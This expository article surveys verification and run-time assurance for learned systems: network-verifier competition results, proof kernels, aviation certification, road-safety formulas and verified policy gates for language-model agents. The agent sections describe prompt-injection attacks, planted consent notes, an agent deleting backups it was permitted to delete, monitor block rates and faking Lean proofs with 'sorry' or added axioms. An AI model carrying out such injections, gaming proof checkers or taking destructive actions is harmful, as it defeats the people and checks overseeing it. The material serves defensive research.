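In VNN-COMP 2026, the competition for network verifiers, a right answer earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and no answer scored zero. Guessing therefore raised a tool's expected score only if its guesses were right more than 15 times in 16. However, the organisers counted a negative total on any benchmark as zero, so once a tool's total on a benchmark was negative, further errors on it did not lower the tool's score. NeuralSAT gave 86 wrong answers on one benchmark and still came fourth overall.

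Nobody knows the right answer to most of the questions in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input, and the organisers run the network on it. If the output violates the condition, the other tool's proof is wrong. A tool is therefore penalised for a false proof only if a competing tool finds a counterexample.

Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the limits by up to a small tolerance. Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, the input must lie between 0 and 1, and the output must not exceed 1. One tool proves that the output stays within its limit, and another submits the input 1.00005 as a counterexample. If the tolerance covers that input, both answers count as correct. Ladner and colleagues explain that the 2026 rules closed this loophole by requiring the input to meet its limits exactly. If such an input produces an output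 that falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the counterexample earns full points but does not count against a tool that claims a proof. Opposite answers can therefore both score only when the output is that close to the limit.

The table shows the wrong answers in the main track and the results on its 60-question soundness benchmark. A dash means the tool has no result there.

| Tool | Wrong answers, main track | Proofs, soundness benchmark | Counterexamples, soundness benchmark | Wrong answers, soundness benchmark |
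|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 0 | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | – | – | – |
| Bright | 0 | – | – | – |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| CORA | 1 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 2 | – | – | – |
| ACT | 10 | – | – | – |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 58 | – | – | – |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| Agate | 955 | – | – | – |

The counts combine false proofs with reports of violations that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate's developer partly blames a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

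The soundness benchmark uses an idea from *SoundnessBench*, in which Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) train networks to contain counterexamples that the usual search methods miss. A tool that claims a proof for such a network must be wrong. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the 2026 version, and its own tool gave one wrong answer. The penalty outweighed the six extra counterexamples the tool found, so vibecheck came first on this benchmark. In *Testing neural network verifiers with known-answer problems*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) also build problems with known answers, and they found tolerance problems and a programming error in widely used verifiers.

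### What vibecheck's record shows

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It came second overall and gave no wrong answers. It settled 3,108 questions, 1,161 of them by finding a counterexample. Those answers require no trust in vibecheck, because the organisers checked each counterexample by running the network on it.

The other 1,947 answers were proofs, for which vibecheck supplied no certificates. The evidence for them is that no competitor refuted any. But a competitor can refute a proof only if a counterexample exists, and vibecheck also found most of the counterexamples that others found, so the useful evidence comes from the ones it missed. On three benchmarks, α,β-CROWN found 22 more counterexamples than vibecheck, and vibecheck left those questions open instead of claiming proofs. That is encouraging, but a tool that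 wrongly claimed a proof in one out of eight such cases would have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 22 independent cases. Also, 14 of the 22 cases came from the traffic-sign networks, for which vibecheck claimed no proofs.

A good record doesn't show that a checker is sound. SobolBox searches for the extremes of a network's output by sampling and optimisation, and reports a proof if the extremes it finds satisfy the condition. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, since the search can miss the true extremes. Yet SobolBox reported 204 proofs, and the organisers counted only two wrong answers.

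Vibecheck's agreement with α,β-CROWN is also weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods, because both use the same kind of linear bounds. The competition also does not test whether a proof holds for the deployed network, with its rounding errors. All these reservations apply equally to PyRAT's clean record, so the results give no reason to trust vibecheck less because a language model wrote it. If verifiers produced certificates, it would not matter who wrote the verifiers. Ladner and colleagues name producing certificates as a long-term goal for the competition.

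### Small kernels and hidden axioms

Proof assistants such as Lean already work this way. People, language models and large programs can contribute to a proof, but a small program called the kernel checks every step against the basic rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. A day after the announcement, the organisation that develops Lean ran the checker on the proof and declared full confidence in it.

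Kernels have bugs too. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in 2020 that the Coq proof assistant's developers had found about one critical bug a year in its kernel. Lean has also had bugs. One defence is to run a second kernel written by someone else, since the two are unlikely to share a programming error. According to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, members of the Lean community ran their own checkers on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which is hundreds of thousands of lines long, and it passed. Lean4Lean, an alternative checker by Mario Carneiro, takes 20% to 50% longer than the official one. A second kernel does not help if the fault is in the logical rules that both implement.

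Even a perfect kernel can accept an unfinished proof. Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, "sorry", works as an axiom that proves any statement. Koomullil (2026), in *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, points out that a program could answer every request for a proof with "sorry" and the kernel would accept each one. A language model could also add an axiom stating that the car never hits the wall and then cite it.

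The remedy is to have Lean list every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used in its lemmas, and to reject the proof if any are unexpected. Koomullil permits three standard axioms. The list also shows whether a proof depends on running compiled code, which would require trusting Lean's compiler too. Someone still has to check that the theorem matches the original question.

### Checking proofs about networks

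A proof log allows a small verified program to check the answer of a large SAT solver. Proofs about networks can work similarly, with linear inequalities as the basic step. Take the earlier network with two units, whose output must be at least −0.5. In the case where x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is 2x₂. A violation would require both

x₂ ≥ 0 and 2x₂ < −0.5.

Multiplying the first inequality by 2 and combining it with the second gives 0 < −0.5, which is impossible. The multipliers 2 and 1 are the certificate for this case. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The checker only multiplies and adds, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding. It also confirms that the cases together cover every input.

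Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker for the network verifier Marabou. They wrote it in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover, so that they could also prove the checker correct. Users therefore no longer have to trust Marabou, which can make rounding errors. But the certificate still applies to the network as computed with exact real numbers, so it would not expose a backdoor activated by rounding when the network runs.

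### From the formula to machine code

For runtime checks, engineers can extend the safety proof to the machine code. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes VeriPhy, a toolchain that Bohrer and colleagues published in 2018. It starts with a model that KeYmaera X has proved safe and the monitors that ModelPlex derives from it. VeriPhy turns these monitors, which are formulas over real numbers, into a program that uses machine arithmetic. CakeML, a compiler that has been proved correct, then translates the program into machine code. Theorem provers check each stage, so the safety result also covers the machine code.

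VeriPhy handles rounding by calculating with intervals. If the program can determine only that the car needs a gap between 54.34 and 54.36 m, it requires 54.36 m. Rounding can then cause an unnecessary intervention, but it cannot make the monitor accept an unsafe command. Rounding inside the learned controller does not matter either, because the monitor checks the number the controller sends. A runtime check therefore avoids the problem Szász and colleagues found in proofs about the network itself.

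Other toolchains stop before machine code. *HELIX* (2026) presents verified compilation of control systems to LLVM IR, an intermediate language, so the translation from LLVM IR to machine code needs a separate proof. None of these methods can prove that the hardware works as its designers describe. Zhang and colleagues, whose system proves GPU programs correct, compare their model of each GPU operation with measurements on real hardware. Their model assumes unlimited memory, so a proof does not rule out a program writing beyond the memory available.

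The table compares the remedies.

| Remedy | Removed from the trusted base | Still trusted | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small kernel | Whoever or whatever wrote the proof | Kernel, axioms, statement of the theorem | One check per proof; a second kernel can more than double it |
| Axiom list | Unfinished steps, added axioms | The permitted axioms | A short extra check per proof |
| Proof log with a verified checker | The solver | Translation of the question into logic | Writing and checking logs that can approach a terabyte |
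| Verified checker for network proofs | The network verifier and its rounding | Match between the real-number network and the deployed one | Writing and checking a certificate for each network and property |
| VeriPhy | The monitor's code, rounding and compilation | Physical model, sensors, processor | Proof and compilation once per model, then a short calculation at every decision |

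## Presenting the evidence for aircraft and vehicles

An airliner may not carry passengers until an aviation authority has approved its design, including its software. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the authority in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the authority in the European Union. A manufacturer with a proved checker must still show, with evidence the authority accepts, how the proof relates to the hazards of a particular aircraft. Both authorities designed their approval methods for software that people write line by line.

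### What certifiers ask of flight software

Both authorities accept the DO-178C standard. The evidence it requires depends on the worst effect a software failure could have, rated from level A (catastrophic) through B and C to D (minor) and E (none). Developers write down requirements, trace the code to them and derive tests from them. They also test how the software handles invalid inputs and equipment failures, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains.

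While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise. Suppose a programmer has left a line in the braking filter that skips the check whenever the speed is exactly 13.7 m/s. No requirement mentions that speed, so probably no test triggers the line, and the tool reports that it never ran. Someone then has to justify the line or remove it, because the software must implement its requirements and nothing else (Cofer, 2020, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*).

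This method would not find the bad patch in the crosswind network. The patch comes from the network's weights, and the code that multiplies and adds them is the same for every input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage of a network. No one can trace a requirement to particular weights, either. The network may also behave slightly differently on the aircraft's computer than on the one that trained it. The FAA accepts on its machine learning page, *Technical Discipline*, that assurance of such systems cannot rely on the traditional methods.

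### Moving the burden of proof

ASTM International's standard F3269, published in 2017 and revised in 2021, offers a way around the problem. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes what amounts to the Simplex architecture, with a monitor and a switch as the decision module. Engineers treat every output of the learned component as unassured, even when its inputs are reliable, and they certify the monitor separately as conventional software.

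The manufacturer then has to prove properties of the monitor, the switch and the fallback, all of which DO-178C can handle. According to Cofer, the standard's developers hoped that the FAA would let operators improve the network after certification without recertifying the whole aircraft. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers.

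Cofer also raises the main doubt, which is whether engineers can always find a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. The monitor for the car approaching a wall is one inequality, but a monitor for a network that interprets camera images needs another way to determine what is in the scene.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

Collins Aerospace, the avionics manufacturer where Cofer works, tried this on an aircraft that steers itself along runways and taxiways. A network estimates the centreline's position from camera images, and the aircraft steers by that estimate. According to the project's website, Assured Autonomy, the demonstration used Deep Taxi, an experimental Boeing system.

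Other networks for the same task illustrate the difficulty. The one in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) has 24 layers and returns the distance from the centreline in metres and the heading error in degrees. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) describes one with about 100 layers and over two million parameters. Each input image consists of 216,000 numbers.

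The Collins system has two safety requirements. The aircraft must stay on the paved surface, and it should not stop on a runway unnecessarily, since another aircraft may be about to land there. Four monitors supply the information:

- The GPS monitor adds up velocity measurements to track the distance from the centreline. It is the preferred source.
- The vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS position.
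- The inertial monitor adds up accelerations, starting from the best estimate of the other two. The system uses it when neither is available.
- The confidence monitor tests whether the camera image resembles the training data, which helps the system decide when to resume normal taxiing after an intervention.

The inertial monitor comes last because a constant error of 0.02 m/s² in measured acceleration produces a position error of 36 m after a minute, whereas a constant error of 0.02 m/s in measured velocity produces an error of only 1.2 m.

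A selector continually picks the monitor with the highest confidence. A second program, the contingency manager, commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT based on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked now. SLOW gives the network time to improve its estimate and leaves more room for error. If an aircraft heading 5 degrees off course brakes at 2 m/s² from 10 m/s, it rolls 25 m and drifts 2.2 m sideways before it stops. From 5 m/s, it drifts only about half a metre.

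The team tested the arrangement with networks it had deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These tests demonstrated single faults, so they don't provide a failure rate.

Testing the network in a simulator complements this work. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched for runway scenarios in which a Boeing taxiing network fails, then retrained it and eliminated several of the failures. He and Schumann compared two networks for a similar aircraft. One had a small bias on one side of the centreline, and the other made substantial errors far from it on the opposite side. The aircraft taxied satisfactorily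 with either network because the steering controller tolerated the errors. Their version of the F3269 switch replaces a network that fails its monitor with the other network if that one meets the requirements, and with the fallback only if neither does.

### The argument for the certifier

An assurance argument is a tree of claims. The top claim is that the system is safe. Lower claims support the ones above them, and evidence supports the lowest claims. Cofer's team generated their argument from a model of the system's architecture, using a tool called Resolute. The main branches of their argument are the claims that the monitors are diverse, that the selector and contingency manager are correct, and that the aircraft does not stop needlessly while a monitor is available.

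For the second branch, software generated the two programs from formal specifications, along with proofs of correctness. Another tool, AGREE, verified contracts between the components, which state what each component guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions. For example, the contingency manager's contract might state that the aircraft stops before it reaches the edge if the selected position is accurate to half a metre.

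These proofs assume, but do not show, that the position is accurate to half a metre. Supporting that assumption requires evidence about the sensors, which is partly statistical. The branch on diversity also needs care, because the vision monitor and the network both use camera images, and a dirty lens could cause errors in both. The GPS and inertial monitors do not have that weakness.

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in a report for the FAA, organise the argument around the Overarching Properties, an alternative to a long list of prescribed activities, and try it on an AI system that helps to align an aircraft with a runway. The applicant argues that the specified behaviour is what the aircraft needs, that the implementation has this behaviour, and that anything extra in the implementation does no unacceptable harm. The last property suits networks better than a ban on unintended functions,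 because a monitor can make an unintended function harmless even if nobody has found it.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

The automatic ground collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters, Auto GCAS, has been in service for years. It contains no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations* makes clear, and the unverified controller it supervises is a human pilot. Pilots who lose consciousness under high acceleration or become disoriented can fly a working aircraft into the ground. Before the system entered service, the Air Force estimated that such crashes caused 75% of F-16 fatalities and 26% of aircraft losses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

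The system continually predicts the path of an automatic recovery, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up hard, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. It takes over when the recovery would only just clear the ground. Its designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Preventing crashes comes third because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. This ranking leaves a small margin, so an error in the map or the predicted path matters more than it would if the system intervened earlier.

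By May 2020, Auto GCAS had saved 10 pilots and 9 F-16s, according to a count by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, that Defence Blog reproduces. More than 600 aircraft carried the system at the time. The numbers of pilots and aircraft saved are probably higher now. In *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026), the U.S. Air Force says it is still expanding and upgrading the system.

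This is good evidence that a safety system can have authority over the controls, intervene rarely and keep its users' trust, but weaker evidence about learned controllers. A pilot who is awake and can see the ground tries to avoid it, whereas a network may output another fatal command as soon as it regains control, as the network driving the line of eight cars did.

### Learned agents on the X-62A

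The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments, some of them flown by learned agents. In a project on missile evasion, agents trained in simulation, and only the best went on to fly the aircraft, against simulated missiles. SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* reports that human pilots took the aircraft up, handed over control with a tablet computer and stood by to take it back.

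In April 2026, an agent received live infrared sensor data for the first time on this aircraft and used it to intercept a real T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights.

The flights had several layers of protection. Every flight carried a safety pilot, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026) describes a parallel series in April that tested improved safety rules, which prevent an agent from breaking operating limits set by the user. Air Force researchers had also published a hazard analysis of a neural flight controller with run-time assurance, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022). Their method is used to look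 for accidents that can happen even when every component works as designed, for instance when the monitor and the pilot both try to take over.

These flights show that learned agents can control a fighter through demanding manoeuvres, but they provide much less evidence about how often an agent would fail without supervision. Even if no dangerous commands occurred in 27 intercepts, the true rate could still be as high as about 10% per intercept, at 95% confidence. The last fallback is also a trained test pilot, which an uncrewed aircraft would not have.

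### Where the aviation rules stand at the end of 2026

EASA began with general guidance that distinguishes AI that assists people (Level 1), AI that acts under human oversight (Level 2) and AI that operates with little or no human intervention (Level 3). In its concept papers, EASA asks applicants for "learning assurance", which is evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the network will perform well on new inputs. For now, Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, EASA accepts only components below assurance levels A and B whose training is supervised and finishes before deployment. It also refuses to lower a network's assurance level just because the network is part of a larger system. A designer who wants to assure the network less rigorously than its monitor will therefore have to justify the difference in the aircraft's safety assessment.

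EASA is preparing binding rules. Its first proposal is dated 10 November 2025, and the latest draft of its concept paper is dated 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. The draft concept paper does discuss reinforcement learning and Level 3. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet published its responses to comments on the proposal, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

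The FAA started from individual applications. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use, and addresses learned systems first. The FAA's test case is a small Collins network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is level D, and the pilot can ignore the advice. The FAA and Collins agreed in writing on the evidence needed to show compliance, and the network received no concessions for being only one part of a larger program. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the FAA cares more about measured properties of the finished network, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, than about the process that produced it.

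SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the industry, are preparing a joint standard that could bring the two approaches together. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the standard's first edition to offline supervised learning at level C or below. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its June 2026 publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026, and lists a report on reinforcement learning as expected in mid-2027.

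EASA's first approvals were also expected to be modest. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names runway-overrun warnings and then traffic detection as the likely first cases, and CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* says a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. EASA's September 2026 summary of its work lists guidance, proposed rules and research, but no approved system. As far as is publicly known, no civil authority has certified a learned component at level A or B, with or without a monitor around it.

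### A safety envelope for road vehicles

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) in 2017. It turns rules of careful driving into formulas that a car can check, whatever software plans its route. The best-known formula gives the gap a car must keep behind another. Let v be its own speed and u the speed of the car in front. During a response time T it may accelerate at up to A, after which it brakes at B or harder. The car in front brakes at no more than C. The gap must be at least

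vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) − u²/(2C).

With u = 0, this is the condition for full acceleration towards the wall. For two cars at 20 m/s, with the earlier values of T, A and B and with C = 8 m/s², the required gap is 54.35 − 25 = 29.35 m. If the gap becomes too short, the car must brake. Similar rules cover sideways distances, right of way and limited visibility. If every road user obeys the rules and the assumptions about braking hold, no collisions occur. If others break the rules, the car may still be in a collision, but under RSS's definitions it will not have caused it.

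Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast examined the assumptions behind the guarantee in 2019. Friction, slope, tyres and brakes all vary, and the guarantee holds only if the car allows for the worst combination. If the rear car might brake at only 3 m/s² on a wet patch while the car in front still brakes at 8 m/s², the required gap doubles to 58.75 m. On a busy road, other drivers would keep moving into that gap, and the car would have to slow down each time. Using typical values makes the car drivable, but the guarantee then no longer holds in the conditions where drivers most need it. Koopman and his colleagues suggest dividing the operating conditions into small classes with separate values for each, which works only if the car can tell which class it is in.

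RSS faces two further objections. It takes the positions and speeds of other vehicles as given, but learned perception usually supplies them, so a car that fails to detect a lorry can obey every formula and still hit it. RSS is also built around blame, but passengers are hurt just as badly in collisions that someone else caused.

Some regulators do use formulas of this kind. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's help. If a slower vehicle cuts in after being visible for long enough, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

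(speed difference)/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds.

For a speed difference of 10 m/s, that is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 m. Manufacturers show compliance through documents, audits and tests on tracks and public roads, and the regulation does not require a proof. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards without prior approval. No regulator is known to have approved a self-driving car based on a formal proof that covers its learned perception.

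## Putting language-model agents behind a verified gate

The safety filter for a car compares one number, the proposed acceleration, with a limit calculated from a few measurements. A language-model agent is harder to supervise. It is a language model connected to software tools that let it search files, send emails, run programs or pay bills. Each proposal is a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its inputs, and an input can be an email or a program of any length. The state includes the company's databases, what a customer has agreed to and how the recipient of an email will react. Many of the possible harms, such as misleading someone in an email, also have no agreed formal definition.

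A gate between the model and its tools can still enforce rules about anything computers record reliably. It can limit which files the agent reads, where their data may go, how much the agent pays and to whom, and which payments need a person's approval. These rules hold whatever the model outputs, so they also hold under prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read.

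### A policy engine proved correct in Lean

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate of this kind, written in the language of the proof assistant Lean. The agent produces ordinary tool calls, and the gate treats each one as untrusted. Separate, trusted software looks up the facts needed to apply the rules, such as who owns an order. Text the agent has read never counts as evidence, so a planted note claiming the customer has already agreed to a charge has no effect.

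A policy can contain permits, which list what the agent may do at all, requirements, which add conditions, and forbids, which rule actions out. The gate allows a call exactly when

some permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid holds, and no rule runs into an error.

The condition about errors guards against missing data. Suppose a forbid rule blocks payments to suppliers on a list, and the list fails to load. LeanGuard refuses to make the payment, whereas a carelessly written program would find no match and pay.

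Rules can also refer to the past, because the gate keeps a journal of earlier calls, results and approvals. A rule can check whether something held at the previous relevant event, whether it has ever happened, or whether a condition has held continuously since some event. It can limit the check to a period of time or to events about the same order. The gate records each call in the journal before the tool runs, so if the connection then fails and nobody knows whether a payment went through, the agent cannot simply send it again.

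Sankar and colleagues defined the policy language separately in temporal logic and proved in Lean that the gate's decisions match this definition for every policy and every history. Lean checks the proofs when engineers build the policy, so nothing has to be proved while the agent runs. The trusted base still includes the rules themselves, the software that looks up facts and turns conversations into records of consent, and the wiring that sends every tool call through the gate.

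### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company writes this policy for an agent that handles invoices:

- The agent may read invoices, orders and the supplier register, and may make payments.
- Before paying, it must have read the invoice, and the invoice must not have changed since.
- The receiving account must be the one in the supplier register.
- The amount must match the invoice and must not exceed the order.
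- The journal must contain no earlier payment for the same invoice.
- For payments above £1,000, a manager must have approved that exact payment in the last ten minutes, and each approval works only once.
- The agent may never change the supplier register.

The agent has read an invoice for £2,400, and the matching order allows up to £2,500. The table follows five proposals in a row.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
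|---|---|---|
| Pay £2,400 to a new account named in an email | Refused | The account is not the registered one, and no manager has approved the payment |
| Change the supplier's account in the register | Refused | A forbid applies |
| Pay £2,400 to the registered account | Refused | No manager has approved the payment |
| Make the same payment after a manager approves it | Allowed | Every rule holds |
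| Make the same payment again because the bank's reply never arrived | Refused | The journal already contains a payment for this invoice |

Now suppose the invoice is for 40 hours of repairs that nobody carried out. The supplier, account, order and approval are all genuine, so the gate allows the payment. The gate cannot enforce a rule that invoices must be honest, because nothing in the records it reads distinguishes this invoice from an honest one. The company could add a rule that requires a signed report of the work, but the gate could not check whether the report was true.

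### The effect on the agent's work

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on 278 customer-service tasks for shops, airlines and telephone companies, using five language models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The policies contain 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. A language model drafted the policies, and people corrected them. One version of the gate only blocks actions, while the other also identifies the failed rule and gives a hint.

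| | No gate | Gate, refusal only | Gate, refusal with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Forbidden calls that changed something | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls blocked | – | 983 | 719 |
| Runs in which a language-model judge saw a violation | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the gate passes only calls that satisfy the policy. The judge's figures are rough, because it also considered rules that nobody had formalised and it made mistakes. When the gate gave reasons, task success fell by 1.8 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance. But success fell by 7.9 points on the shop tasks and rose slightly on the others. One of the shop rules was stricter than the benchmark's policy, which may explain part of the loss. Agents often repeated a refused call, but this gate, unlike the statistical checker discussed earlier,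 gives the same answer until the facts or the journal change.

The loss can be much larger if people withhold permissions. On a second benchmark, which includes prompt-injection attacks, the agents had permission to read data but not to change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. About half of the legitimate tasks lost were medical ones in which the gate refused to register the patient. Most of the others required a change that the agent had no permission to make, such as a booking, a trade or an email. In the telephone company's tasks, which rarely require changes, legitimate success stayed at 75% while direct attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. In the attacks that still succeeded, the gate had allowed no call that changed anything, and the harm was in what the agent told the user, which the gate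 does not check.

Sankar and colleagues do not report how much time the gate adds to each call. They do time a related search, in which Lean looks for a small edit that would make a refused call acceptable and proves that the policy allows the edited call. For example, if an agent has spent £60 of a £100 budget and proposes to spend £70, the search can suggest £40. It found an edit for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong input, with a median time of 2 milliseconds and a maximum of 70. Language models often take seconds to produce a call, so checks on this scale would hardly slow an agent down. The search ran only on recorded refusals, so the agents never received its suggestions.

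### Following data from file to file

LeanGuard relies on tools whose effects engineers have described in advance. Many agents instead run arbitrary commands on a computer, and the text of a command does not reveal everything it will do. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, holds back its network traffic and records which files it reads and writes. The changes become permanent only if the policy allows them.

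Each file has a label such as "public" or "sensitive", and the labels follow the data. Suppose an agent uploads a public report to an outside website, overwrites the report with a sensitive inventory and then repeats the upload. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, although the two commands are identical, because the file is now labelled sensitive.

Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove seven properties of their 24-rule policy for action sequences of any length. One is that data labelled secret never reaches an outside computer. Another is that the agent cannot gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data. The proofs cover the actions that Tether infers from its recordings, but only testing supports the inference itself.

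On recorded runs of coding agents whose actions it can track, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Auto Mode, a language-model monitor in Anthropic's coding agent, blocked 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. Tether's false-alarm rate might be higher on other runs, because Sistla and colleagues refined its policy on runs from the same benchmarks. The recording software slowed their experiments.

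Of the runs that Tether could not fully track, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other would need a monitor that understands the content, for instance to notice malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. Permitted actions can also cause harm without an attacker. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that has to free disk space, finds a folder of backups named "active", takes this to mean unfinished backups, and deletes the database's only restore points, which it has permission to do. The paper proposes having a panel of different language models vote on each action the agent proposes. The panel typically took 1.5 to 4 seconds. In tests, it approved 0.3% of unsafe proposals, compared with 18.5% for a single model, but this measured error rate does not prove that its next decision will be correct.

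### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A rule about payments limits an agent's actions but doesn't cover their consequences. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose guarantees that do. Their framework adds three components to a powerful AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. The crosswind car is a small example, with four equations as its world model and staying on the road as its specification.

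The guarantee may be probabilistic. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann suggests specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. If a power grid has a 2% chance of a blackout over a winter without the AI, a specification might allow at most 2.1% with it.

### What ARIA has funded and changed

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper".

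The programme has funded a lot of theory. ARIA's *Funded projects* includes work by Komendantskaya, who helped verify the crosswind car, and Giacobbe, who developed the neural certificates for hardware. It also includes Kosoy's research on learning theory, which ARIA now lists as closed.

The plan then changed twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI had advanced faster than he expected, so there was little point in paying a team to train models to use the programme's tools. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this to the tools. It later cancelled a second round of funding for applications such as energy and supply chains, although the first-round projects continue. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, those projects were meant to show a safer way of offering powerful AI than open chat access, but high-risk AI had become openly available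 anyway. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple in spring 2026 (ARIA, 2026), adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now concentrates on open-source tools that let AI agents write software along with proofs about it. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists £20 million for cybersecurity, with £2.5 to £3.5 million for each of three to six teams. These teams must build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and other teams will then attack the software. The call was still open in autumn 2026, when Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gave 31 October as the next deadline.

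Work in industry is at an early stage. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and begun working with companies. As far as is publicly known, no powerful AI yet runs behind a gatekeeper of the kind ARIA planned in 2024.

### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs can cover only rough approximations of the physical world, and that the most serious threats involve systems, such as the human body, that are far too complicated to model. Proponents answer that modellers can make cautious assumptions where knowledge is poor. Ammann's programme calls for models that can include uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to, and monitors that compare the model's predictions with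 what happens.

This reply works for a firewall or a braking system, where engineers can bound what they don't know and still have a usable system. It does not yet work for general AI systems, because they deal with people. If the model allowed for every reaction a person might have to an email, including disastrous ones, the verifier could approve almost no emails. If the model ruled some reactions out, it would have to predict how people behave, and nobody knows how to show that such predictions are right. A monitor may also detect a wrong prediction only after the damage is done.

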